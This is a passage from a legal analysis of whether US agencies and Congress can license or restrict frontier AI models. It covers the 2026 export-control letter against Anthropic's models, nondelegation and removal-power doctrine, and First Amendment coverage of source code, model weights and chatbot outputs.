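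The emerging-technology provision, section 4817, has a different problem, because Congress set up a process for deciding which technologies qualify, with several agencies taking part and a chance for the public to comment. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, four House members asked whether the department had followed that process (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced their own AI bills the next month. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). This may be a good answer for the military-intelligence rule, which has long allowed such letters, but it is weaker for section 4817, since an interim control on an emerging technology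 makes sense only after someone has identified the technology.

Some critics, including the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further and said the letter violated the president's own executive order of June 2, which disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. The argument has political force, but the disclaimer is too limited to give it much legal force.

### Whether remote use is an export

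Even if the models were dangerous enough to control, the department's power covers only exports and similar transfers. Its regulations define an export mainly as sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (a "deemed export"). When someone uses Claude online, they send a prompt to Anthropic's computers and get an answer back, but the model itself stays on those computers.

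*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, or any access to the running model. Weights are the easiest case because anyone who has them can run a copy, so sending them abroad looks much like sending a blueprint. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added the weights of certain advanced models to the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. A control on weights would have affected the few foreign employees who handle them, not Anthropic's customers, who never receive them.

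The government could make a more inventive argument based on the model's outputs. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions for building such a tool, the answer might be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replied that Lutnick's letter did not identify any outputs or any controlled items they would help build. The letter required a license for the whole model, even for a foreign user who wanted help with a cover letter. Rozenshtein observed that the government would have to defend this requirement as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

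That leaves access to the running model, where the department's own past positions weaken its case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. In a 2016 rule, the department added that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act two years later, while this practice was in place. Under *Loper Bright*, a view that an agency held before the statute and for years afterward is good evidence of what the statute means, unlike a new view in a private letter.

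The government could argue that giving someone access to an AI model is close to giving them the technology, which isn't true of older software. The reason is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compared AI models with ordinary software, which engineers can also reverse-engineer, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreign person in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, as a deemed export. The comparison is a good one, but the essay doesn't settle how a court should treat someone known to be distilling a model for a foreign military.

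A bill in Congress also weakens the government's case. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access to items already under its authority. Its sponsors apparently thought the department lacked that power. Judges are wary of reading an old statute in light of a later bill, which may only be meant to remove doubt, so the bill is supporting evidence at most.

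The major questions doctrine would strengthen the challenge if it applied. The department had changed its reading of the law and used a power for the first time. Both are among the factors Kavanaugh considers when the doctrine does apply, though he would not apply it to foreign affairs. The government could say that an order about two products from one company is not a major question. A challenger would reply that what matters is the power claimed. If answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, the department could require licenses for a great many online services with foreign users or employees. But a judge could reject the letter as it applied to remote users without deciding any of this, because on an ordinary reading most of them received no export.

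IEEPA might have been a better fit for online services, because it covers transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury already uses it to keep some cloud services from Russia. But the president would first have to declare an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad, and the Act bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. After *Learning Resources*, a court would also scrutinize any new use of the Act.

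None of these laws would support the full license or shutdown order. Export controls and IEEPA both require a foreign connection, so neither gives officials a general power to decide whether an American company may train a model or offer it to Americans. The June letter cut off American users only because Anthropic could not quickly tell them apart from everyone else.

### What a court could still review

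The best arguments against the letter might still have lost in court. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. For those decisions, the department doesn't have to publish a proposal and take comments, and a company can't use that Act to have a decision set aside as arbitrary. The exemption makes it much harder to challenge the letter on the ground that the government singled out Anthropic. The R Street Institute noted that the same jailbreak technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, yet OpenAI received no similar order. In an ordinary case, an agency that treated two similar products so differently would have to explain why.

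The exemption also removes the provision on which *Loper Bright* rested. A challenger can still argue that an official acted ultra vires, meaning beyond any legal power. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed such a claim under an earlier export law that also restricted review. But the Supreme Court made these claims very hard to win in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The challenger must show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. A judge could therefore think that remote use is probably not an export and still rule for the government, because no provision expressly forbids the department from treating it as one.

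Constitutional claims also remain available, so a developer could argue that the government had punished it for its views, restricted its speech or denied it a fair procedure. In a separate dispute, a federal judge granted Anthropic summary judgment on claims of First Amendment retaliation and denial of due process after the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk. In theory, a company could also ignore a letter and contest its legality when the government tried to impose a penalty, but few would, since a willful violation of the export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

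The only lawsuit over the June letter came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion had a better claim to standing than an ordinary user would, because it had a contract for the service and said that losing the service threatened its whole business. It alleged that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). IEEPA's rule on informational materials is at least a specific prohibition, but Lutnick had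 not relied on IEEPA.

The government never had to answer these arguments. On June 26 Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a new evaluation of diversion risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and keep Mythos 5 to approved American organizations, the Atlantic Council reported. Officials thus obtained much of what a licensing law might have required, without a statute setting the terms or a judge reviewing them.

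Legion dropped its suit after access returned. One of its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. If Legion had continued, the government would have called the case moot, and Legion could have cited *FBI v. Fikre* in reply. Kessler's July testimony would have helped Legion, because he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they avoided the voluntary review.

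## How much choice Congress may leave to an agency

If Congress enacted a licensing law, officials would no longer have to rely on export controls or a Korean War statute, but developers could still argue that the new law left officials too much choice. Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing that power to anyone else. Congress may leave decisions to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

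Challengers have rarely won by arguing that Congress left an agency too much choice, and all four model mandates would probably survive that argument. A law that left the final decision to private auditors, or to a commission that the president could not control, would be much more likely to be struck down.

### The intelligible principle test

The phrase "intelligible principle" comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had set a tariff of four cents a pound on barium dioxide and had let the president raise or lower the rate by up to half to offset differences between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge raised it to six cents, and an importer objected that only Congress could set tariffs. The Court upheld the law because Congress had chosen the policy and the president was only applying it.

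Seven years later the Court struck down two parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act, which was central to President Roosevelt's economic recovery program. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan* (1935), the justices objected that the Act let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced beyond state quotas but did not specify when he should do so. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935), prosecutors had charged a Brooklyn poultry business with breaking the Live Poultry Code, which covered everything from wages to how customers picked their chickens. The Act let the president approve such codes for almost any industry, with little guidance beyond the general aim of economic recovery. These remain the only two cases in which the Court has struck down a statute for giving the executive too much discretion, as the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) noted.

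*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) shows how lenient the test became. The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". A lower court wanted a criterion for how much pollution is too much, but the Supreme Court said it had never required one. It read "requisite" to mean neither more nor less than necessary, and every justice voted to uphold the provision. But the Court said Congress must give more guidance when an agency's rules will affect the whole economy than when they settle a technical definition. It also held that an agency can't fix a defective statute by adopting narrow rules of its own. If an AI licensing law lacked an intelligible principle, the Secretary of Commerce could not supply one by regulation.

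The nondelegation doctrine seemed about to revive in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had created a national sex offender registry and let the attorney general specify how it applied to about half a million people convicted before the law passed. Prosecutors charged one of them, Herman Gundy, with failing to register. Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, upheld the law by reading it to require all of them to register as soon as feasible, which left the attorney general little choice. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the Court's approach to delegation if a majority were willing. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, dissented and proposed a stricter test.

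### Floors, ceilings and Gorsuch's alternative

The Supreme Court did not revive strict limits on delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund, paid for by telephone carriers, that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate or cap, and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) only to collect an amount "sufficient" for the purpose. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that this word set a minimum but no maximum, so the commission could in theory demand trillions of dollars.

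The Court rejected the challenge by six votes to three. Kagan, now writing for a majority, held that "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum, because twice the necessary amount would be excessive. The maximum limits the agency only if Congress has said what the money is for. She found that it had, because the statute named the beneficiaries and limited the subsidies to services that are affordable, essential and already common in American homes. In cases like this, judges ask whether Congress has stated a general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power clearly enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed.

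Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, would have required Congress to set the tax rate itself, or at least a cap. Kagan called the results absurd, because a law letting the commission collect up to $5 trillion would be upheld while one with tight limits stated in words would be struck down. Gorsuch answered that voters would at least know whom to blame for a $5 trillion tax. That is a fair point about elections, but it doesn't show that a very high cap would restrain the agency.

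His broader alternative comes from *Gundy*, and the challengers in *Consumers' Research* had not asked the Court to adopt it. Under it, Congress must make the policy decisions itself when it regulates private conduct. It may leave the executive to fill in details or to find the facts that trigger a rule Congress has written. It may also give the president wide discretion in areas where he already has constitutional power, such as foreign affairs.

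Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch's opinion in *Gundy*, joined Kagan's in *Consumers' Research* in 2025. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* reports that in June 2026 the justices passed up a chance to change the test when they declined to hear a Georgia refrigerant company's challenge to a 2020 law on hydrofluorocarbons. A developer suing soon would almost certainly face the lenient version of the test. But the majority in *Consumers' Research* declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services, and Gorsuch took this as a sign that the test still has some force.

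### Three ways to write a license

Suppose Congress were choosing among three clauses:

- A developer needs a license for any model that the Secretary finds to pose an unacceptable risk.
- A developer needs a license for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary may move this line to address the harms listed in this Act.
- The Secretary shall license any model that a private auditor certifies.

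A judge following Kagan would ask what kinds of risk the "unacceptable risk" clause covers. If the rest of the statute dealt with mass-casualty attacks, the phrase would give about as much guidance as the one in *Whitman*. If the statute said nothing more, the Secretary could require licenses because a model might eliminate jobs or give biased answers. Even then, the judge would be more likely to narrow the clause than to strike it down. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), a workplace benzene case, the controlling opinion read a broad safety statute to require a finding of "significant risk", partly to avoid a nondelegation problem.

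The clause would probably fail under Gorsuch's approach, because Congress would have left the main policy decision, how much danger the country should tolerate, to the Secretary. Gorsuch also warned in *Consumers' Research* that a phrase with a settled meaning in one field may mean little in a new one. "Unacceptable risk" has no history in AI regulation comparable to the long history of "just and reasonable" in setting utility rates. However, courts have upheld very broad grants of authority to nuclear and broadcasting regulators.

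The clause with the compute threshold would pass Kagan's test much more easily, because Congress would have set the threshold itself and listed the harms that justify changing it. Gorsuch would probably accept the threshold but might object to letting the Secretary change it. He reads *Hampton* as upholding the tariff law because the president could change the rate only within numerical limits and only after finding specific facts. Congress could copy that design by letting the Secretary set the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27, but only after finding that models of that size can cause one of the listed harms.

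The threshold clause determines who must apply for a license but not who gets one. If the rest of the Act gave no ground for refusal, the Secretary would have the kind of unguided choice that the Court rejected in *Panama Refining*, and the clause would fail under both approaches. The model license avoids this problem because the Secretary must grant it when a developer shows that there is no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. That is probably enough under current law, but Congress would make the license less vulnerable to challenge by defining catastrophic harm, as H.R. 9925 does with figures for deaths, injuries and property damage. The two reporting mandates raise little difficulty, since Congress itself would decide what developers must disclose.

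Justice Kavanaugh argued in a concurrence that the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* deference had already eased many worries about broad delegations. Gorsuch replied that rules for reading statutes can't help when Congress gives its power away in plain words. An explicit AI licensing law would fit that description. It would defeat most objections that the agency lacks statutory authority, so challengers would have to rely more on nondelegation.

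The government would add that AI is a matter of national security, where Kavanaugh thinks the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role. Gorsuch would also let Congress delegate more in foreign affairs, but requiring a license to train a model in Virginia for American customers looks like ordinary regulation of private conduct. In *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, Farber (2026) agreed with Gorsuch that broad emergency and security powers invite abuse, but rejected his remedy.

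### Private auditors

The auditor clause raises a different objection because it gives the decision to someone outside the government. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. It called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", since the producers could use the power against their competitors. Congress then wrote a new law under which boards of coal companies only proposed prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

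The FCC also relies on a private company, which estimates the subsidy fund's costs and adds up the carriers' revenues. The challengers in *Consumers' Research* complained that the commission approved these figures without really reviewing them. The majority answered that a private body may advise an agency as long as its recommendations can't take effect without the agency's approval, even if the agency approves them freely.

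The auditor clause fails this test because the Secretary "shall" license whatever the auditor certifies. If Congress instead wrote that the Secretary "may" grant a license after considering an auditor's findings, the clause would probably be valid, though it would still need a standard for that decision. An understaffed Commerce Department office could then approve every certificate it received without creating a private delegation problem. Justice Jackson went further in her concurrence, doubting that the Constitution contains any separate rule against private delegation.

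The government might defend the original clause by pointing to federal student aid, which students can use only at colleges that a private accreditor has approved. The comparison is imperfect because a college that loses accreditation loses access to federal money but can keep teaching, whereas a developer without a certificate could not lawfully train or release its model.

Congress might also want auditors to investigate or penalize developers, and the appeals courts disagree about how closely an agency must supervise such work. The disagreement is over a 2020 law that put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of horse racing's doping and track safety rules, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2022 that the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress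 then let the FTC change them, and the court accepted that change. But in 2024 it struck down the Authority's enforcement powers, because the Authority could investigate and punish people before the FTC had any say.

After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court told three appeals courts to reconsider their horse racing decisions. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits, which disagree about enforcement, both kept to their earlier views. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025, relying on the FTC's oversight. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026) again upheld the system for making rules and rejected the system for enforcing them. By then, Oklahoma and other states that had lost in the Sixth Circuit had already asked the Supreme Court to hear their case (*Oklahoma v. United States*, 2026, docket). The Authority responded in late August.

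The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which would hear appeals over final emergency orders under H.R. 9925, has taken a position closer to the Fifth Circuit's. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), it held that a private regulator of stockbrokers probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision. An AI law would therefore be safest if an auditor's adverse finding had no legal effect until an official had reviewed it afresh. H.R. 9925 would have an Under Secretary license the auditors, but licensing alone would not give an official control over the consequences of an audit.

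Auditors with power to bind developers would also face an objection under the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers, with Senate approval for the most senior. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry 2026) argues that directors of a private body with government power must be appointed in the same way. If courts agreed, an auditing firm could not simply hire the people who make its binding decisions.

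### Whether criminal penalties raise the bar

H.R. 9925 would punish willful violations with prison. The Supreme Court has never required more than an intelligible principle when a delegation carries criminal penalties, but it has left the possibility open. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), two defendants had made a drug that the government had temporarily banned under a statute aimed at any "imminent hazard to the public safety". They argued that Congress must give more specific guidance when an agency's decision can send someone to prison. The Court did not decide that question, because the statute would have passed a stricter test. Before banning a drug, the attorney general had to consider its history of abuse, the extent of that abuse and the risk to public health, and to give 30 days' notice.

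The shutdown order uses similar words, since the Secretary must find an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. Unlike the drug law, it doesn't list factors to consider, and adding some would be an easy way to reduce the risk that a court strikes it down. *Gundy* was also a criminal case, and Kagan's opinion applied the ordinary test. But a challenger could cite *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), in which the Court explained its two 1935 decisions partly by saying that they involved power to create new crimes in fields without settled law, and AI safety also lacks settled law.

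Congress can reduce the risk by itself defining the crime and setting the punishment. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), shepherds had grazed sheep on a forest reserve without the permit the Agriculture Department required. The Court upheld the prosecution because Congress had made it a crime to break the department's rules and had set the penalty. A statute that made it a crime to release a covered model without a license would follow the same pattern, but it would also have to satisfy the due process rule against vague criminal laws.

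### Who may control the agency

Congress has often given technical regulation to a commission whose members the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved this design for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming misconduct or neglect, and on June 29, 2026, the Court ruled for him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters.

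This poses no problem for the model mandates, because the president can already dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at will, but it would rule out an independent AI licensing commission. Roberts allowed that some offices carry no executive power and gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). An agency that refused licenses, fined companies and ordered shutdowns would be much more like the FTC than a central bank.

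According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*, Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". An independent office could therefore study AI risks and advise Congress. It probably could not enforce the law, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official Congress can remove may not carry out a statute.

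If Congress created a commission whose members were protected from removal by the president anyway, a developer might argue that the whole agency was unlawful. *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality* (Somin, 2026) raises that possibility for existing agencies that Congress meant to be independent. A court would more likely strike down the removal protection and keep the agency, as the Supreme Court did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). Congress could make that outcome more certain by stating in the law that the licensing power should remain in force if a court strikes down the protection.

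*Slaughter* may also make a broad license easier to defend. In *Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh had suggested two ways to deal with broad delegations to independent agencies: let the president fire their leaders, or apply a stricter nondelegation test to them. The Court has now let the president fire the leaders, which leaves less reason for a stricter test. The ruling also creates a risk for developers, because a president who disliked a company could tell the Secretary to deny its license and fire an official who didn't comply. The company would then have to rely on the license's legal standard and on its own constitutional rights, including freedom of speech.

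## When AI code, weights and outputs count as speech

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", so a developer could use it to challenge a licensing rule only if the rule restricts speech. Judges disagree about when software is speech, and they have barely begun to consider whether chatbot output is.

Lawyers distinguish coverage from protection. The First Amendment covers an activity if it applies to that activity at all, and protects the activity if it invalidates the restriction. It doesn't cover a robber's note to a bank teller, even though the note consists of words. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment covered a man's burning of his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Court still upheld his conviction because the government had reasons unrelated to his message for wanting men to keep their cards.

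If an AI licensing rule restricts no speech, a court will apply only rational-basis review, and a rule meant to prevent mass deaths would easily pass. If the rule restricts speech, the government will usually have to satisfy at least intermediate scrutiny, and perhaps the stricter test for prior restraints.

First Amendment coverage may differ for each part of an AI system. Developers write source code, use it to train weights, run the weights on their servers and send the outputs to users. The First Amendment probably covers published source code and most written answers, but probably not weights that people merely run. A rule requiring a license to train a model is therefore easier to defend than one requiring a license to release it.

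### Three cases about code

In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a national security item and required a license to export it, which included posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in source code, which programmers write and read and another program translates into the object code that a computer runs. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to publish the code, the paper or even his instructions in plain English.

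Judge Fletcher ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a case in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. Cryptographers had testified that they use source code to state ideas precisely and test each other's work, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that it cared only about what the code did when someone ran it. Fletcher answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this shouldn't let the government license speech. Her answer is stronger now that people direct AI agents in ordinary English.

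The ruling was narrow. Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code because the evidence did not cover it. Snuffle was also unusually easy to defend as speech, since its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and lacked a component needed for encryption. Even so, one of the three judges dissented, calling encryption code a building tool that is more like conduct than speech. Later that year a majority of the circuit's judges voted to rehear the case, and Chief Judge Hug's short order in *Bernstein* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in California, where a judge may find *Bernstein* persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

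Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but might need a license to export the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the broadest ruling on code, Chief Judge Martin of the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The government had conceded that source code can convey ideas, which made the holding easier to reach. In his view, a program's function matters only when a judge weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. Martin sent the case back without deciding whether the license requirement was valid.

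In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), movie studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Federal law bans the distribution of such tools. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed that both source code and object code are speech when they convey information to a person. But it reasoned that a program, unlike a recipe, can act after a single click, without anyone reading it and deciding to follow it. The court therefore treated code as a mixture of speech and function and applied intermediate scrutiny. It upheld an order against posting the program because the law was aimed at the program's ability to unlock DVDs.

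The *Corley* court also considered who receives the code. A programmer is speaking when sending code to another programmer, but not when sending it to a computer. Communication with the program's user may or may not be speech. On this point the court relied on its earlier decision in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), about software that generated signals to buy and sell currencies. The sellers had told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing". The court held that signals used in this way were not protected speech, although they might have been if a customer had treated them as advice to consider.

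### The Third Circuit's test of expressive use

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns on a 3D printer. One of these guns, the Liberator, is a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state, except a registered or licensed gun manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. The company sued, together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files.

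On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against them. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment can cover code but that judges may not assume it does. Whoever claims coverage must show that the particular use of the code that the law burdens communicates ideas. Judges should consider:

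- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Code with a function but no expressive purpose or use falls outside the First Amendment altogether.

Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music. She wrote that playing and composing are always expressive, so a score has no purely functional use, while a program can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She also thought that code does not count as speech merely because it could teach somebody something. Robbing a bank, she noted, using an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, can teach bank robbery. She added that laws against distributing ransomware are not unconstitutional merely because they restrict programmers. The ransomware point is a little unfair to *Junger*, because Martin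 would have considered the harm ransomware does when he weighed the government's interest, and a ban would almost certainly have survived.

The plaintiffs also argued that their files were information. They cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krause treated that remark as dictum, meaning that the decision did not depend on it. She thought the files were more like aeronautical charts, which the Ninth Circuit has compared to a compass because pilots use them as tools rather than reading them for ideas.

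The complaint failed for two reasons. It listed file formats without explaining which files could program a printer, and some of the files, such as plain-text notes about federal gun laws, clearly fell outside the statute. It also asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value without saying what any file communicated or how people used it. The trial judge had invited the plaintiffs to add these details, but they declined. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether the gun files were speech. An AI developer could avoid the same mistake by describing who reads its code or outputs, and why.

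Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the Third Circuit's ruling had improved technology companies' chances of claiming First Amendment protection for code, because the court had accepted that code can be speech. The plaintiffs' lawyers saw the ruling as a setback. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) asked the Supreme Court to reverse it. They argued that a program's function may justify regulating it but can't stop it from being speech. They pointed out that judges begin by treating incitement and threats as speech, even though these also have practical effects. They added that the D.C. Circuit, in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), had described the appeals courts as agreeing that code is speech, though the government had conceded in that case that the First Amendment applied. A federal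 judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test on February 27, 15 days after the ruling.

The disagreement with the Sixth Circuit is real, but this case is less suited to resolving it than Blackman and Flores suggest. *Junger* concerned source code, and Krause noted that 3D-printer design files may be neither source code nor object code. The Supreme Court could also take up only the petition's other question, whether the New Jersey court should have returned the case to Texas, where it began.

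The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (No. 26-184, 2026) shows that New Jersey first waived its right to respond. The Court requested a response on September 24, which suggests that at least one justice wanted to look more closely. The state filed its opposition on November 25, and the Court had taken no further action by December 2.

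### Source code and weights

Training code has the best claim to be speech. In the Sixth Circuit, the First Amendment covers it simply because it is source code. The Second Circuit would cover it when one programmer shares it with another, and Fletcher's reasoning would cover it because AI researchers, like cryptographers, use code to explain their methods. In the Third Circuit, the developer would have to prove that the code was used to communicate with people. A laboratory that published its code alongside a research paper probably could, but a company that kept its code secret and only ran it would struggle because the code would mainly instruct a computer.

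Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who work at two AI safety organizations, reached a similar conclusion in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They observed that engineers write and discuss training algorithms and that universities teach them. But this would do little to defeat the model mandates, because none of them stops a developer from publishing training code.

Weights are a harder case for developers. Mark and Scher argued that weights are not speech because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one, and the numbers instruct a machine rather than a person. They compared weights to object code and wrote that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it in *Bernstein*. This overstates the ruling, since Fletcher left the question open. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who analyzed the June export letter, took much the same view of weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute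 Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He emphasized that people distribute weights mainly so computers can run them.

*Junger* doesn't settle whether model weights are speech. Martin relied on the fact that programmers prefer to communicate in source code, but they don't communicate in weights. A developer could cite his other point, that something can be functional and still expressive, but would first have to show that the weights express something. The Second Circuit protected object code partly because experienced programmers can read it. No one can read a large model's weights that way, although researchers use special tools to study how a model represents facts and ideas.

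That research could matter most in the Third Circuit, where the same file could be speech in one setting and not in another. Suppose a university posts a model's weights so that other scientists can examine them. It could name the intended readers and describe what they would learn. A company that posts the same weights so that customers can run a coding assistant would have a much weaker argument that they are speech. A licensing rule for releases would apply to both, so the university might win an as-applied challenge even if a facial challenge failed.

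### A hosted model and its answers

Most people use advanced AI through a website or an app and never receive the source code or the weights. A developer defending a hosted model would therefore argue mainly that the model's outputs are speech. An answer about tax law or the French Revolution looks like speech, but it is less clear whose speech it is. Scholars on both sides agree that today's models have no constitutional rights of their own.

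Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a chatbot's answer is not the speech of anyone with First Amendment rights. Developers build chatbots that can say almost anything, so the answers include many ideas the developers never considered. He compared developers to parents, since not everything a child says is the parents' speech. He also argued that the answer isn't the user's speech, because the user only asked the question.

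Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson took the opposite view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They thought developers might have some speech rights in what their models produce, but they put more weight on users' rights to read and to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, not those of the foreign governments that produced the mail. Salib's side could distinguish the case on the ground that human beings wrote the propaganda.

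Mark and Scher also thought the First Amendment would protect outputs, but as the speech of a person using a tool. A user can intend to express something through a model even if the result is unpredictable. This theory works well for someone who has a chatbot draft an opinion column and then publishes it. The right to read is a much better basis for protecting the answer when someone asks which medicines are dangerous together, because that person wants to learn something and has no message to send.

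Free-speech groups favor broad coverage. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argues that the First Amendment applies to AI as it did to the printing press and the internet, and that existing exceptions, such as those for fraud and defamation, already let the government punish abuses. Salib favors narrower coverage but accepts that the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to listening and to tools for making speech. The two sides therefore disagree more about how strictly a judge should review a rule on outputs than about whether a judge should review it at all.

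The Supreme Court came close to the issue in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies remove and rank posts. The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed under its own content rules, even if algorithms apply them. It did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. Justice Barrett, concurring, raised the case of a platform that lets an AI tool decide for itself which posts are hateful, and asked whether any human has then made an expressive choice. Blackman and Flores cited a part of her opinion more favorable to speech claims, where she wrote that an algorithm may just carry out a human choice.

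An AI developer could use *Moody* to defend its written rules about what a model should refuse to discuss or how it should treat political topics. The government could not easily dictate those rules. But most of a model's answers don't follow from any such rule, and Barrett's question remains open for those answers.

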